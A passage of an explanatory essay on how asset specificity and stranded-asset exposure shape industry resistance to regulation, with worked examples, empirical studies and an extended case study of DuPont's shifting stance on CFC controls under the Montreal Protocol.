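# Asset specificity, stranded assets and industry resistance to regulation

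## What asset specificity and stranded-asset exposure mean, and what they predict

Asset specificity is the share of an asset's value that its owner would lose by moving it to its next best use. Economists developed the idea to explain contracts and mergers. Political scientists use it to ask why some industries fight a new regulation for decades while others complain for a while and then comply. One answer is that a firm resists a rule in proportion to how much of the firm's value the rule threatens and how little it could recover by using the threatened assets for something else. The usual contrast is between DuPont, which drew about 2% of its sales from ozone-depleting chemicals (CFCs) and could sell substitutes for them, and coal and oil companies, whose reserves make up most of what they own. The same reasoning should apply to any industry a government might restrict, including the companies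 that train the most capable AI models.

Asset specificity is a term from transaction cost economics, which studies the costs of making and enforcing deals. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, built much of that field. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he asked how far an owner could redeploy an investment to other uses or users without losing productive value. He was concerned with bargaining between companies. A toolmaker who cuts a die for the door of one car model has made something that no other carmaker wants. Once the die exists, the carmaker can demand a lower price, and the toolmaker will accept a large cut before scrapping the die. Toolmakers expect this, so they ask for long contracts, or the carmaker ends up making its own dies.

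A bakery gives the everyday version. Its delivery van is worth $20,000 to the business and would fetch $18,000 from a florist, so the van's specificity is 10%. Its brick oven, also worth $20,000 where it stands, would come out of the wall as $1,000 of steel and rubble, which makes a specificity of 95%. The $1,000 is the oven's salvage value. The other $19,000 is what the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian called a quasi-rent in 1978: value that exists only as long as the asset stays in its present use. (Salvage value depends on the next best use and not on the next buyer, and the two are easy to mix up. Shares in a coal mine sell in seconds, but what the buyer gets is still a coal mine.)

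A stranded asset is one that loses most or all of its value before the end of its expected life because of a rule, a technology or a change in the market. A motel can be stranded when a new motorway bypasses its road. The building is as sound as before, but hardly anyone drives past it. If the owners could easily turn it into flats, the bypass would cost them little, so stranding requires specificity as well as an adverse change. Exposure is the share of an owner's total value that is lost. It is close to 100% for a couple who have put everything into that motel, and a fraction of 1% for a chain with five hundred motels. Some owners also gain replacement business, meaning new sales that a rule creates for a firm it restricts. When a town bans plastic bags, a wholesaler that stocks both plastic and paper loses sales of plastic bags but sells more paper ones.

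### From stuck capital to lobbying

Williamson's toolmaker worries that a customer will change the terms after the money is spent, and a government can do the same. Once a company has sunk money into a refinery, a new tax or emission limit can take away much of the refinery's value before the owner would consider closing it.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplies the usual terms for two responses to dissatisfaction with a shop, a party or a state. People can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change things (voice). Those who can't easily leave are left with voice. Owners of highly specific assets are in this position because leaving is expensive for them, and lobbying is a form of voice.

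Trade economists reached much the same conclusion with the specific-factors model, which Ronald Jones and Paul Samuelson put into its modern form in 1971. In the model, workers can move between industries but capital cannot. Suppose that out of every $100 of steel, $60 goes to wages and $40 to the mill's owners, and that cheap imports then push the price down by 10%. Steelworkers can take jobs elsewhere, so the mill can cut their wages only slightly, say by 4%. The same steel now brings in $90, of which wages take $57.60 and the owners keep $32.40. The owners' income has fallen by 19%, almost twice as much as the price, because they cannot move their capital to another industry. A regulation that adds 10% to the cost of making steel has about the same effect.

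The older Stolper–Samuelson theorem assumes instead that capital, like labour, moves freely between industries, so trade policy should set capital as a whole against labour as a whole. If neither can move, owners and workers in the same industry should want the same policy. The economist Stephen Magee checked this against testimony on the American trade bill of 1973 and found that unions and management in the same industry mostly took the same side.

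Hirschman saw that a believable threat to leave makes a complaint more effective. An owner who can move a factory abroad next year may get a lenient rule without hiring lobbyists, because officials can guess that the factory will otherwise leave. A mobile firm's silence is therefore weak evidence that it does not mind a rule. The prediction about specific assets is best read as mainly about who has to fight a rule, and much less about who wins.

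### A firm's stake in a rule

Four quantities are enough to describe what a firm stands to lose. V is the value of the affected assets without the rule. S is their salvage value once the rule bars or shrinks the present use. R is the value of any replacement business, and C is compensation, meaning payments or free permits that the government gives to owners for what the rule destroys. Then:

stake = V − S − R − C

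The line summarises the ideas above and comes from none of the authors named. If the stake is positive, the firm loses from the rule and should oppose it, and if it is negative, the firm gains and should support it. The sign therefore predicts the firm's stance, while the size predicts its effort, since a firm can oppose a rule but have too little at stake to pay a lobbyist.

Specificity is 1 − S/V. Exposure is (V − S) divided by W, the total value of the firm, and it splits neatly in two:

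exposure = (V/W) × (1 − S/V)

A firm is heavily exposed only if the threatened assets are a large part of the firm and have little value elsewhere. A firm can have very specific assets and low exposure, as in the left-hand column.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm (W) | $50 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Affected assets (V) | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Salvage value (S) | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
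| Loss (V − S) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Specificity | 91% | 91% |
| Exposure | 2% | 83% |

It is surprisingly hard to show with ordinary economics that a small firm will fight regulation desperately while a large one barely reacts, though most people instinctively expect this.

Suppose a firm that spends x million dollars on lobbying defeats the rule with probability x/(x + 10), so that $10 million buys an even chance. If its owners care only about money, they will choose x to maximize 1,000x/(x + 10) − x, which gives x = 90, or $90 million. This result doesn't depend on W, so both firms should spend the same amount to save $1 billion.

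Specificity still matters in this exercise because it affects the size of V − S. Replacement business matters too. If the large firm gains $900 million of new sales under the rule, its stake drops to $100 million and its best lobbying budget falls to about $22 million. The share, however, does not matter in this exercise. A case like DuPont's, with a small share and a good substitute, cannot on its own show whether the small share or the substitute mattered.

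The same $90 million is 0.18% of the large firm's value and 7.5% of the small firm's. A researcher who measures resistance by dividing lobbying by firm size will therefore find that exposed firms lobby far harder, even if exposure had no effect on their behaviour.

### What would make the share matter

Something has to be added, then, and there are several candidates, of unequal strength.

Bankruptcy can strengthen or weaken the small firm's resistance. Suppose the firm owes lenders $500 million. Without the rule, its shareholders' stake is worth $700 million. With the rule, the firm is worth $200 million, all of which goes to the lenders. The shareholders lose $700 million and the lenders lose $300 million. The shareholders therefore have less to lose than the owners of the large firm, and if they alone decide the lobbying budget, by the formula above they should spend about $74 million.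 Bankruptcy strengthens the small firm's resistance only if the collapse itself destroys value, through legal fees, fire sales and lost customers, or if the lenders also lobby against the rule.

Managers' jobs are a better reason. A large firm that closes a division can move its executives to another one. The executives of a single-line firm, whose value rests mostly on one product or kind of asset, lose their jobs, and much of what they know may be useless to another employer (Williamson counted human skills among specific assets). They also lobby with the shareholders' money. Where shareholders supervise loosely, the company is likely to fight to protect its executives' jobs as well as its owners' billion.

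Who owns the firm also matters a great deal. An investor with shares in two hundred companies has no reason to care whether a given loss bankrupts one of them or only weakens another. A founding family or a state with most of its wealth in a single firm has few other assets to absorb such a loss, and will pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

Reputation is probably the main reason the large firm gives in. It has $48.9 billion of other business, with customers, employees and regulators who may hold a grudge if it fights. At a lobbying budget of $90 million, its expected net gain from fighting is $810 million, which would be wiped out if the fight cost it 1.7% of its other business. The small firm has only $100 million of other business and could lose all of it and still be better off for having fought. On this reasoning, the large firm gives in because fighting could cost it too much,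 and the size of its loss from regulation relative to its total value doesn't matter. One testable prediction is that a diversified firm should resist more when it can do so out of sight, for instance through a trade association.

These assumptions are all plausible, but each holds for some firms and not for others, so evidence is needed to show that firms resist regulation in proportion to their exposure. The arithmetic implies only that they resist more when their assets cannot be put to other uses.

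### Existential politics

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) argue in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* that climate politics is mainly a contest between owners of different kinds of assets. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, speed up climate change and lose value when governments act against it. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry regions, lose value when governments fail to act. Their account challenges the habit of treating climate change as a free-riding problem, in which every country would like the others to cut emissions.

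Distributional politics is all politics over who gets what. Colgan and colleagues divide it along two dimensions, the importance of an asset to its holder and the risk of its total elimination, and existential politics is the part where both are high. Falling wages do not qualify because they are a marginal adjustment, nor does a tariff that makes avocados unaffordable, because people can eat something else.

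The axes match the two parts of exposure fairly well. Importance corresponds to V/W, and total elimination corresponds to a rule so strict, and a salvage value so low, that S/V is near zero. But Colgan and colleagues include a way of life in importance, as well as financial value. They also expect a change in the kind of conflict, while the proportional hypothesis predicts only a steady increase. They do not say how large a share of an owner's wealth makes an asset central.

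They place owners on a spectrum by the mix of assets each one holds and the cost of changing that mix. Oil companies are at one end because their capital is in reserves, drilling technology and refineries that earn money only from fossil fuels. Insurers are near the other end because they pay for storm damage. Many banks and funds are in between and can shift their holdings as fast as they can find buyers.

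Colgan and colleagues argue that selling a threatened asset does not remove the interest in defending it. If the owner of a coal mine finds a buyer at full price, the buyer takes on the same interest. If no one will pay full price, the present owner can't sell without a loss and so still has reason to defend the mine. Saudi Arabia, for example, could hardly leave the oil business without a major loss on its reserves. This argument is right about the total amount of opposition a rule will meet, but a sale can change how effective that opposition is, because the new owner may have less of a reputation to protect or better political connections. Betz and Pond (2020), in *Political Ownership*, argue that when political leaders change, people with connections to the new leadership take over firms and people who have lost their connections give them up. They expect this more among firms with immobile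 assets, which are more vulnerable to government policy. If so, threatened assets may tend to pass to the owners best able to defend them.

Colgan and colleagues also assume that valuable assets bring political power, partly because their owners can pay lobbyists and partly because governments hesitate to damage an important industry even without lobbying. A rule that reduces an asset's value therefore also reduces its owners' power to get the rule repealed. If one side stays more powerful for long enough, its policy becomes self-reinforcing, and if neither does, policy may go back and forth. Owners who understand this have a reason to fight rules early, even those that cost them little for now.

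Compensation should be able to end asset owners' resistance, and sometimes it does. Colgan and colleagues give the example of Britain, where Parliament paid slave owners when it abolished slavery. They explain that such deals can fail because owners who expect a better offer later have reason to refuse the current one. A promise that owners do not believe is worth nothing to them, so C in the stake formula has to be the compensation they expect to receive.

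Their best evidence against free riding is about obstruction. A free rider is happy for others to cut emissions, while the owner of an oil field wants nobody to cut them. Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which makes sense for an owner of oil and very little sense for a free rider. (That some countries cut emissions on their own, which Colgan and colleagues also cite, is weaker evidence. A country in a free-riding model still does some cutting for its own benefit, just less than everyone would like.)

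Amanda Kennard argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) that a firm's stance depends on its position relative to its competitors, so a firm may support a costly climate rule if the rule costs its rivals more. This does not fit easily with sorting firms by their assets. Colgan and colleagues accept the point and list it as one of three ways alliances can change, along with shifts in the balance of an owner's assets and changes in which group of owners controls an organisation. They then set it aside because others have explored it. That reply is thin, but the omission does limited harm, because sales won from harder-hit rivals result from the rule and can be counted in the firm's stake under R. Still, a firm's own balance sheet is not enough to predict its stance. Exxon, with as much climate-forcing property as anyone, backed a nominal carbon tax, according to Colgan and colleagues to forestall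 heavier costs and regulations. A firm in that position compares the rule with the alternative it expects, so V should be the value of its assets under that alternative.

Culture is the theory's other difficulty. Norway is rich in oil and relatively friendly to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues attribute this to its culture and structure, and to its conversion of oil income into a sovereign wealth fund, which makes the nation's wealth less specific. In the Polish coal town of Bełchatów, where the mine and power company employs 8,000 of about 60,000 residents, people venerate the miners' patron saint and defend coal as patriotic. Colgan and colleagues explain such cases in two stages. Assets set people's economic interests, and politics, identity and institutions then shape what people do about them. This is a sensible description, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders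 can always attribute an owner's unexpected behavior to the second stage.

### Tests on individual firms

Two studies directly test how asset specificity affects firms. Both examine firms seeking help against competition rather than resisting regulation, but the same logic applies to any firm that can't easily move its assets to another use.

In *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999) studied Norwegian companies in the 1980s. The oil boom had given the government money for subsidies, and firms under competitive pressure could either adapt or ask for some of it. The researchers measured specificity by how much a firm spent on research and development and how hard it was for its workers to find other jobs. They measured political behaviour by joint contacting, in which managers and workers' representatives both approached Parliament and the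 government on the firm's behalf. This measure is well chosen because the specific-factors model implies such an alliance when neither capital nor labour can easily move to other uses. Research intensity and job immobility each predicted joint contacting, independently of the firm's size and its dependence on exports.

Job immobility is a close measure of asset specificity. Research spending is a more doubtful one. Knowledge about one product may be worthless outside it, but firms also use laboratories to find their next product, so a company with good chemists may be able to switch products more easily than one without. Joint contacting records who made contact, but not how hard they pushed.

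Egerod and Justesen (2021), in *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, used antidumping petitions from nineteen jurisdictions. In these petitions, a firm claims that a foreign competitor is selling a product below the price it charges at home, and the authorities can put a duty on the product if they agree. They matched petitioners to company accounts and measured specificity as the share of total assets that are fixed, meaning plant, property and equipment that the firm cannot liquidate within a year. The average was 56%. They had this ratio for about half of the petitioning companies, and full financial data for 1,030 observations, about a fifth.

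About 84% of those petitions succeeded, which left little room for improvement, but firms with more fixed assets still did better. In Egerod and Justesen's online appendix, the coefficient on specificity is 0.285 in the model with country and year effects and financial controls. This means a firm one standard deviation above the average, with about 75% fixed assets, was roughly 5 percentage points more likely to win than an average firm, before counting any spillover between firms. Among firms seeking protection for the same product, the coefficient drops to 0.119, or about 2 points, so a good part of the overall pattern comes from differences between products.

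The evidence on the size of the duties is weaker. With financial controls, duties were about 19% larger for each standard deviation increase in a firm's asset specificity. Among makers of the same product, the figure is about 8% and significant only at the 10% level. In a model with country and year effects but no financial controls, the association is negative. It turns positive once revenue and total assets are added, and those two variables have a correlation of 0.97 in the raw data. The result for whether firms win or lose stays positive in all these versions, so it deserves more trust.

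Egerod and Justesen also tried to rule out other explanations for their results. Controlling for a product's past protection, in case firms buy fixed assets because they expect protection, reduces the estimates but does not eliminate them. Dropping individual firms or unusual countries changes little, and 74 Chinese petitions outside the main sample give nearly the same coefficient for duty size. Egerod and Justesen found no sign that specificity mattered more for firms with many employees or large tax payments, which counts against the idea that governments were protecting votes or revenue.

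That leaves lobbying as the explanation Egerod and Justesen favour, but they observed no lobbying beyond the petition itself. Every firm in their sample petitioned, and they measured the authorities' decision. Antidumping law requires proof that imports have injured a domestic firm. A firm that cannot move its capital is likely to suffer more injury, so officials who strictly applied the law might produce the same correlation without being lobbied. The sample also excludes firms that did not petition. Park (2024), in *Firm Connectivity and Trade Protection Under Global Value Chains*, found that many firms remain silent on their own industry's antidumping petitions or oppose them.

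The fixed-asset ratio is also an imperfect measure of specificity, because it ignores differences between fixed assets. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma collected data on what companies' assets would bring in liquidation. In the average industry, fixed assets would bring 35% of their book value, so they can reasonably be treated as specific on the whole. But Kermani and Ma also found that mobility, durability and customization strongly affect how much of its value an asset keeps. A fleet of lorries and a blast furnace with the same book value count equally in the ratio, even though the lorries are much easier to move to a new owner.

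Because the ratio leaves out workers' skills and Alt and colleagues' measures leave out machines, a drug developer with a large laboratory and rented offices would count as highly specific in the Norwegian study and quite mobile in the antidumping one. It is encouraging that such different measures give similar results, but their differences also mean that neither study confirms the other's measures.

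Neither study tests exposure, because their measures describe a whole firm rather than the assets that a particular decision would affect. A chemical company with nine-tenths of its money in plant and equipment has a high fixed-asset ratio even if the rule applies to a single production line that could switch to another product within a month.

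## CFCs: why DuPont fought controls for twelve years and then backed them

The 1987 ozone treaty allows a closer test because it restricted one family of products, made by companies that earned most of their money from something else. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn and are barely toxic. In the mid-1980s manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, blow bubbles into plastic foam, clean circuit boards and, outside the United States, propel aerosol sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written partly with the help of DuPont officials, reports that fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production.

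DuPont was the largest of them, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its CFC sales were about $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. CFCs made up 2% of company sales in 1987, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Together, these figures imply total sales of about $30 billion. Some of that was oil, because DuPont had bought the oil company Conoco in 1981, but even if oil had made up half the total, CFCs would have been only 4% of the rest.

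CFCs were also a poor business. The patents had expired decades earlier, the industry had more factories than it needed, and prices had not risen faster than inflation for over ten years. Falkner describes the profit margins as below average, so CFCs were probably an even smaller share of DuPont's value than of its sales.

### Twelve years of opposition

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. A DuPont vice president, Raymond McCarthy, told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990).

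In 1974 DuPont also made a promise that it would later regret, to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they threatened health. It repeated the promise in full-page newspaper advertisements in 1975 (it had advertised its lead additives for petrol in much the same way in the 1920s). Meanwhile it asked for a delay of two or three years so that scientists could check the theory, and it joined other chemical companies in spending $3–5 million on the research. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

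Consumer companies began to abandon CFCs before the government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its sprays, and other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then banned most aerosol uses from 1978. DuPont had been working on a less harmful propellant but did not yet have one to sell, and a spokesman complained that the timetable left the company "without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

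European governments refused to copy the ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban also left them with the idle factories that kept prices down for the next decade. After this, DuPont had good reason to fear any rule that applied only in the United States.

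In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the restrictions to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped to set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to oppose the plan. A diversified company with a reputation to protect might be expected to fight through an association, although DuPont had put its own name on the advertisements of 1975. The Alliance had little to do, because the public had lost interest, the Reagan administration did not want new rules, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16% to 2–4%.

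DuPont then stopped funding research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but customers would not switch while CFCs were on sale. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Estimates of what DuPont had spent on the search differ widely. Falkner gives $70 million for the second half of the 1970s, but another estimate is $3–4 million a year, or at most $20 million over the same period. If the higher estimate is right, DuPont had a much larger head start when the question came up again.

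### The reversal

In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. None of the models had predicted it. Researchers argued for another two years about whether CFCs were the cause, but the discovery mattered politically at once. By 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up.

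In June 1986 two scientists in DuPont's Freon division, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began their own review. CFC output had recovered from the aerosol ban and was growing by several per cent a year. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried, and senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise further.

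DuPont announced its new position that September in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, the division's director. The company still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but it could not say what rate of growth would be safe, so it called for a worldwide limit under the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on the ozone layer from the year before. It also made a fairly open request for a market for substitutes, saying they could be on sale in about five years if somebody supplied the incentive, which neither the market nor regulators had yet done.

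The Montreal Protocol, agreed in September 1987, covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. It required industrial countries to cut their CFCs by half by about the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. *Competitive Implications of Environmental Regulation* (Svoboda 1996) notes that the treaty could take effect only when at least eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the United States would not be bound alone. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA had wanted a complete phaseout in ten. The company accepted the treaty as preferable to a stricter American law, but only after US officials had convinced it that European producers would gain no advantage.

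DuPont did not intend to go further. On 22 February 1988 three senators wrote to remind the company of its promise from the 1970s. Heckert refused on 4 March, writing that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March Heckert told the senators that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely, but he gave no date. The Los Angeles Times reported the exchange in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

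Historians disagree about which of the two changes mattered more. Falkner considers the March 1988 announcement the key event, and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school teaching case, also centers on it. Maxwell and Briscoe think management had really made the decision in 1986 and that the panel's report only sped it up. They have a point, because a cap on production gives every customer with a growing business a reason to start looking for alternatives. But Heckert's letter of 4 March is hard to explain if the company had already settled on a total phaseout.

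### Why the stance changed when the share did not

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business throughout. This low exposure did not stop the company from resisting controls for twelve years. It also can't explain why the company later backed them, because the exposure hardly changed while the other parts of the company's stake did.

DuPont backed controls partly because the alternative to a treaty had changed. By 1986, Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont was now comparing a worldwide limit on CFCs with a national one, rather than with no limit, and it knew from the aerosol ban how much a national limit could cost.

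DuPont's other reason for backing controls was the chance to sell substitutes. It expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. In 1980 that price made them unsaleable. The chemistry had changed little since then, but the prospect of a worldwide limit made the substitutes valuable because customers would have to buy them despite the price. The high price was now their main attraction for DuPont.

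If a substitute sells at five times the old price, the company needs only 20% of its old volume to keep its revenue level. At ten times the price, it needs 10%. The world produced 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985. DuPont's quarter of that would be about 570 million pounds, sold at an average of roughly $1.05 a pound, for revenue of about $600 million. At five to ten times that price, it could bring in the same amount from about 57 to 114 million pounds. A plastics trade paper, read out in a court hearing that McSpotlight (1994) transcribed, gave a lower estimate, putting the cost of substitutes at up to three times that of CFC-11. At three times the price, DuPont would have had to keep a third of its volume.

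The substitutes were harder to make and needed new plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but few companies could make them, so DuPont expected better margins. Suppose it earned 5% on CFCs and could earn 15% on substitutes (both figures are invented). It would then make $30 million a year from either $600 million of CFCs or $200 million of substitutes. At five times the price of CFCs, $200 million of substitutes is about 7% of the old volume. DuPont could therefore sell much less than before and still have extra profit to help pay for the plants.

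Customers were unlikely to object much to higher prices. A refrigerator containing a dollar's worth of CFCs would cost $4 to $9 more to make, a small increase for a large appliance. Customers worried more about whether they could get a substitute at all and whether it would work in existing equipment.

A limit also helps producers before they sell any substitute. In an industry with too many factories, a cap on everyone's output raises prices, as a cartel would. The American government implemented the limits by allocating allowances to producers and importers, as McFarland (2007) describes in his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*. Those allowances were worth money, so they were a form of compensation.

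The small share may still have mattered, because the plan was risky. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that one promising replacement for a CFC solvent proved so toxic to laboratory animals that DuPont's biologists warned managers off it before the two-year test had finished. DuPont's main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioners, a compound called 134a, faced at least five years of tests. The small share gave DuPont no reason to take this risk, but it made the risk bearable, since only about 2% of sales depended on the results rather than the company's survival.

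The case also bears on how to measure specificity. DuPont's CFC plants had limited use for making substitutes, but its chemists, toxicologists and sales force could all move to the new products. Because its laboratory made the company mobile, the case supports the doubt about treating heavy research spending as a sign that a firm can't easily switch products, as Alt and colleagues did in their study of Norway.

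### Other companies under the same treaty

ICI and Atochem also had large laboratories, but they had more to lose than DuPont from an early limit because they were still selling CFCs for aerosols and neither faced a government threatening to act alone. When DuPont changed its position in 1986, European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They accepted a limit only at a level that allowed some growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Once it was signed, both companies declared their support and joined the competition to develop substitutes. DuPont spent the most on this work, with more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

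Smaller producers could not afford research on that scale, so some shared the cost. Kali-Chemie and ISC developed substitutes together, and thirteen producers were among the founding members of two joint programmes for testing toxicity and environmental effects. Maxwell and Briscoe count the small firms as the main losers from the treaty, especially those in developing countries, whose governments wanted access to the new technology. The treaty parties set up a fund to help these countries but rejected compulsory licensing, and that decision protected the large companies' advantage. If the hypothesis is right, the small producers should have fought controls hardest. Neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Falkner describes the small producers' lobbying in enough detail to tell whether they did.

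Hoechst, the largest German producer, had even less at stake than DuPont. CFCs brought in DM 200 million a year, or 0.5% of its turnover of about DM 40 billion. It endorsed a phaseout in December 1988, nine months after DuPont, but in 1994 became the first chemical company to stop production. Falkner's explanation is that managers were moving the company out of cheap bulk chemicals and did not want more bad publicity for so small a business. The small share does seem to have had an effect of its own here, because it made the damage to Hoechst's name look out of proportion to the sales.

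Dow Chemical is a useful contrast. It had sales of $17 billion and some 2,000 products, and it made 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a cleaning solvent that also destroys ozone. When governments considered adding the solvent to the treaty in 1990, Dow defended it. Svoboda describes a product manager who had spent six months at congressional hearings and in meetings with journalists and environmentalists. Like DuPont, Dow was large and diversified. But many of the solvent's users could switch to cleaning with water and detergents, or to other processes that did not need a chemical of this kind, so the rule offered Dow much less new business. It did offer some, because the solvent was a possible raw material for one of the CFC substitutes. Governments added it to the treaty anyway. (Methyl bromide, a pesticide that came under the treaty later, had more specialised producers.)

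### DuPont's own account and other explanations

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. Heckert wrote that the company did not hesitate once it had hard evidence. Another official told Congress that in the week of the decision nobody had discussed what it would do to the company's finances. McFarland's testimony of 2007 describes the phaseout as voluntary and unilateral, and points out that it came two years before governments agreed to one. (He also calls DuPont the inventor of the chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe credit the laboratories of General Motors.)

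The dates in March 1988 fit this account well. McFarland was the scientific panel's only member from industry, and as soon as its report was out, he and Steed recommended ending almost all production. The events of 1986 fit less well, because DuPont changed its position while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute and while the company itself reported no lasting change in global ozone. Its stated reason, that CFC use had started to grow again, was at least a scientific one. The greater difficulty is that other companies were reading the same reports, yet most of the industries that used CFCs still said in 1988 that the treaty was strict enough. New evidence can explain why the question became urgent for everybody at the same time, but not why DuPont answered it differently.

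Reputation is a more plausible explanation for DuPont's change of position in 1988. Its promise of the 1970s had become a liability, and the senators' letter embarrassed it in public. DuPont's head of external affairs urged his colleagues to announce a phaseout before a competitor did, so that DuPont would get most of the credit. The next year its new chief executive, Edgar Woolard, called for a "corporate environmentalism", the subject of *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019). But DuPont had not given way under a great deal of hostile publicity in 1975. Concern for its reputation probably made it move sooner and more visibly once there was a commercial case for doing so.

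Maxwell and Briscoe give as much weight to how the company was organised. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought that the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental law did it no good. DuPont helped to draft a law on toxic chemicals in 1976, and in 1980 it broke with its trade association to support one on cleaning up waste sites. A hostile profile entitled *Du Pont* claims that the chairman told a trade magazine in July 1975 that the ozone theory was "a science fiction tale". If so, he was less diplomatic about CFCs. DuPont was also organising the Alliance against the EPA in 1980, the year it supported the waste law. Shapiro's methods gave the company people who knew regulators and could anticipate rules, but did not make it accept rules against its own products.

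### What DuPont lost after the phaseout

DuPont soon found that a ban on CFCs did not force customers to buy a similar chemical. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which Maxwell and Briscoe describe as the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont was still looking for a replacement when firms such as AT&T switched to water-based or plant-derived cleaners, or changed production so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's substitutes. German refrigerator makers also switched to hydrocarbons after a Greenpeace campaign.

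Users whose equipment ran only on CFCs behaved differently. American carmakers asked for exemptions, pointing out that the air conditioners in 140 million cars would need topping up for years. DuPont had planned to stop production at the end of 1994 but continued for another year at the Clinton administration's request, as Roberts (1994) reported in a grocery trade paper. Electronics firms used CFCs in one step of a process they changed often anyway, whereas car owners could only refill or replace their old air conditioners. This difference is largely what one would expect from asset specificity, though refrigeration companies also had close ties to the chemical producers and were content to wait for them.

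Congress took back part of the gain from scarcity with a windfall profits tax on CFCs. It also restricted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), close relatives of CFCs with 2–10% of their effect on ozone. DuPont had hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and it argued that even the possibility of limits would discourage investment in substitutes. Congress nevertheless voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC. According to its annual report, DuPont had invested more than $500 million in alternatives to CFCs by 1993, nearly equal to a year of its old CFC sales.

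The dispute over HCFCs shows the influence of product lines more clearly than anything in the 1980s. DuPont and Atochem had expanded their HCFC production, and in 1992 they helped win permission for large buildings to use the chemicals in air conditioners until 2030. ICI had added no HCFC capacity and had moved faster into hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer. It told the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. European governments had held back the original treaty, but all except France were soon pressing for stricter limits on HCFCs than the United States would accept.

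DuPont's own record shows the same thing over time:

| Rule | DuPont's stance | What DuPont could sell instead |
|---|---|---|
| US aerosol restrictions, 1970s | Opposed | No propellant ready |
| EPA plan to extend them, 1980 | Opposed | Substitutes too dear to compete |
| Worldwide limit, 1986–87 | Supported | Substitutes in about five years |
| Complete phaseout of CFCs, from March 1988 | Supported | HCFCs and HFCs |
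| Early limits on HCFCs, from 1990 | Opposed | HFCs, not yet ready for every use |

These products were a small part of DuPont's business in every row, so exposure cannot explain the pattern. The last column fits it well, but the rows are not independent tests. Scientific knowledge and political pressure were also growing over the period, and expecting a rule gave DuPont a reason to develop substitutes it could sell.

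HFCs later became a target because they are powerful greenhouse gases. In February 2006 DuPont announced that it had found refrigerants for cars with about 3% of the warming effect of HFC-134a. In May 2007 McFarland suggested to Congress a cap on HFCs that strongly warm the climate, with special treatment for those that do not. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut the chemicals in stages. Its industry supporters included Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015, and both had patented replacements to sell. The pattern recurred, except that this time the producers had the replacement before they asked for the rule.

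## Methyl bromide: specialised producers and growers under the same treaty

Governments added methyl bromide to the Montreal Protocol in 1992, five years after agreeing to limit CFCs. Farmers use this colourless, toxic gas to kill fungi, weeds, worms and insects in the soil before planting, and exporters fumigate nuts, fruit and logs with it. According to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, growers inject it about two feet into the ground and cover the field with plastic sheets, but 50–95% of it eventually reaches the atmosphere. In the stratosphere it releases bromine, which destroys ozone about 40 times as fast as chlorine.

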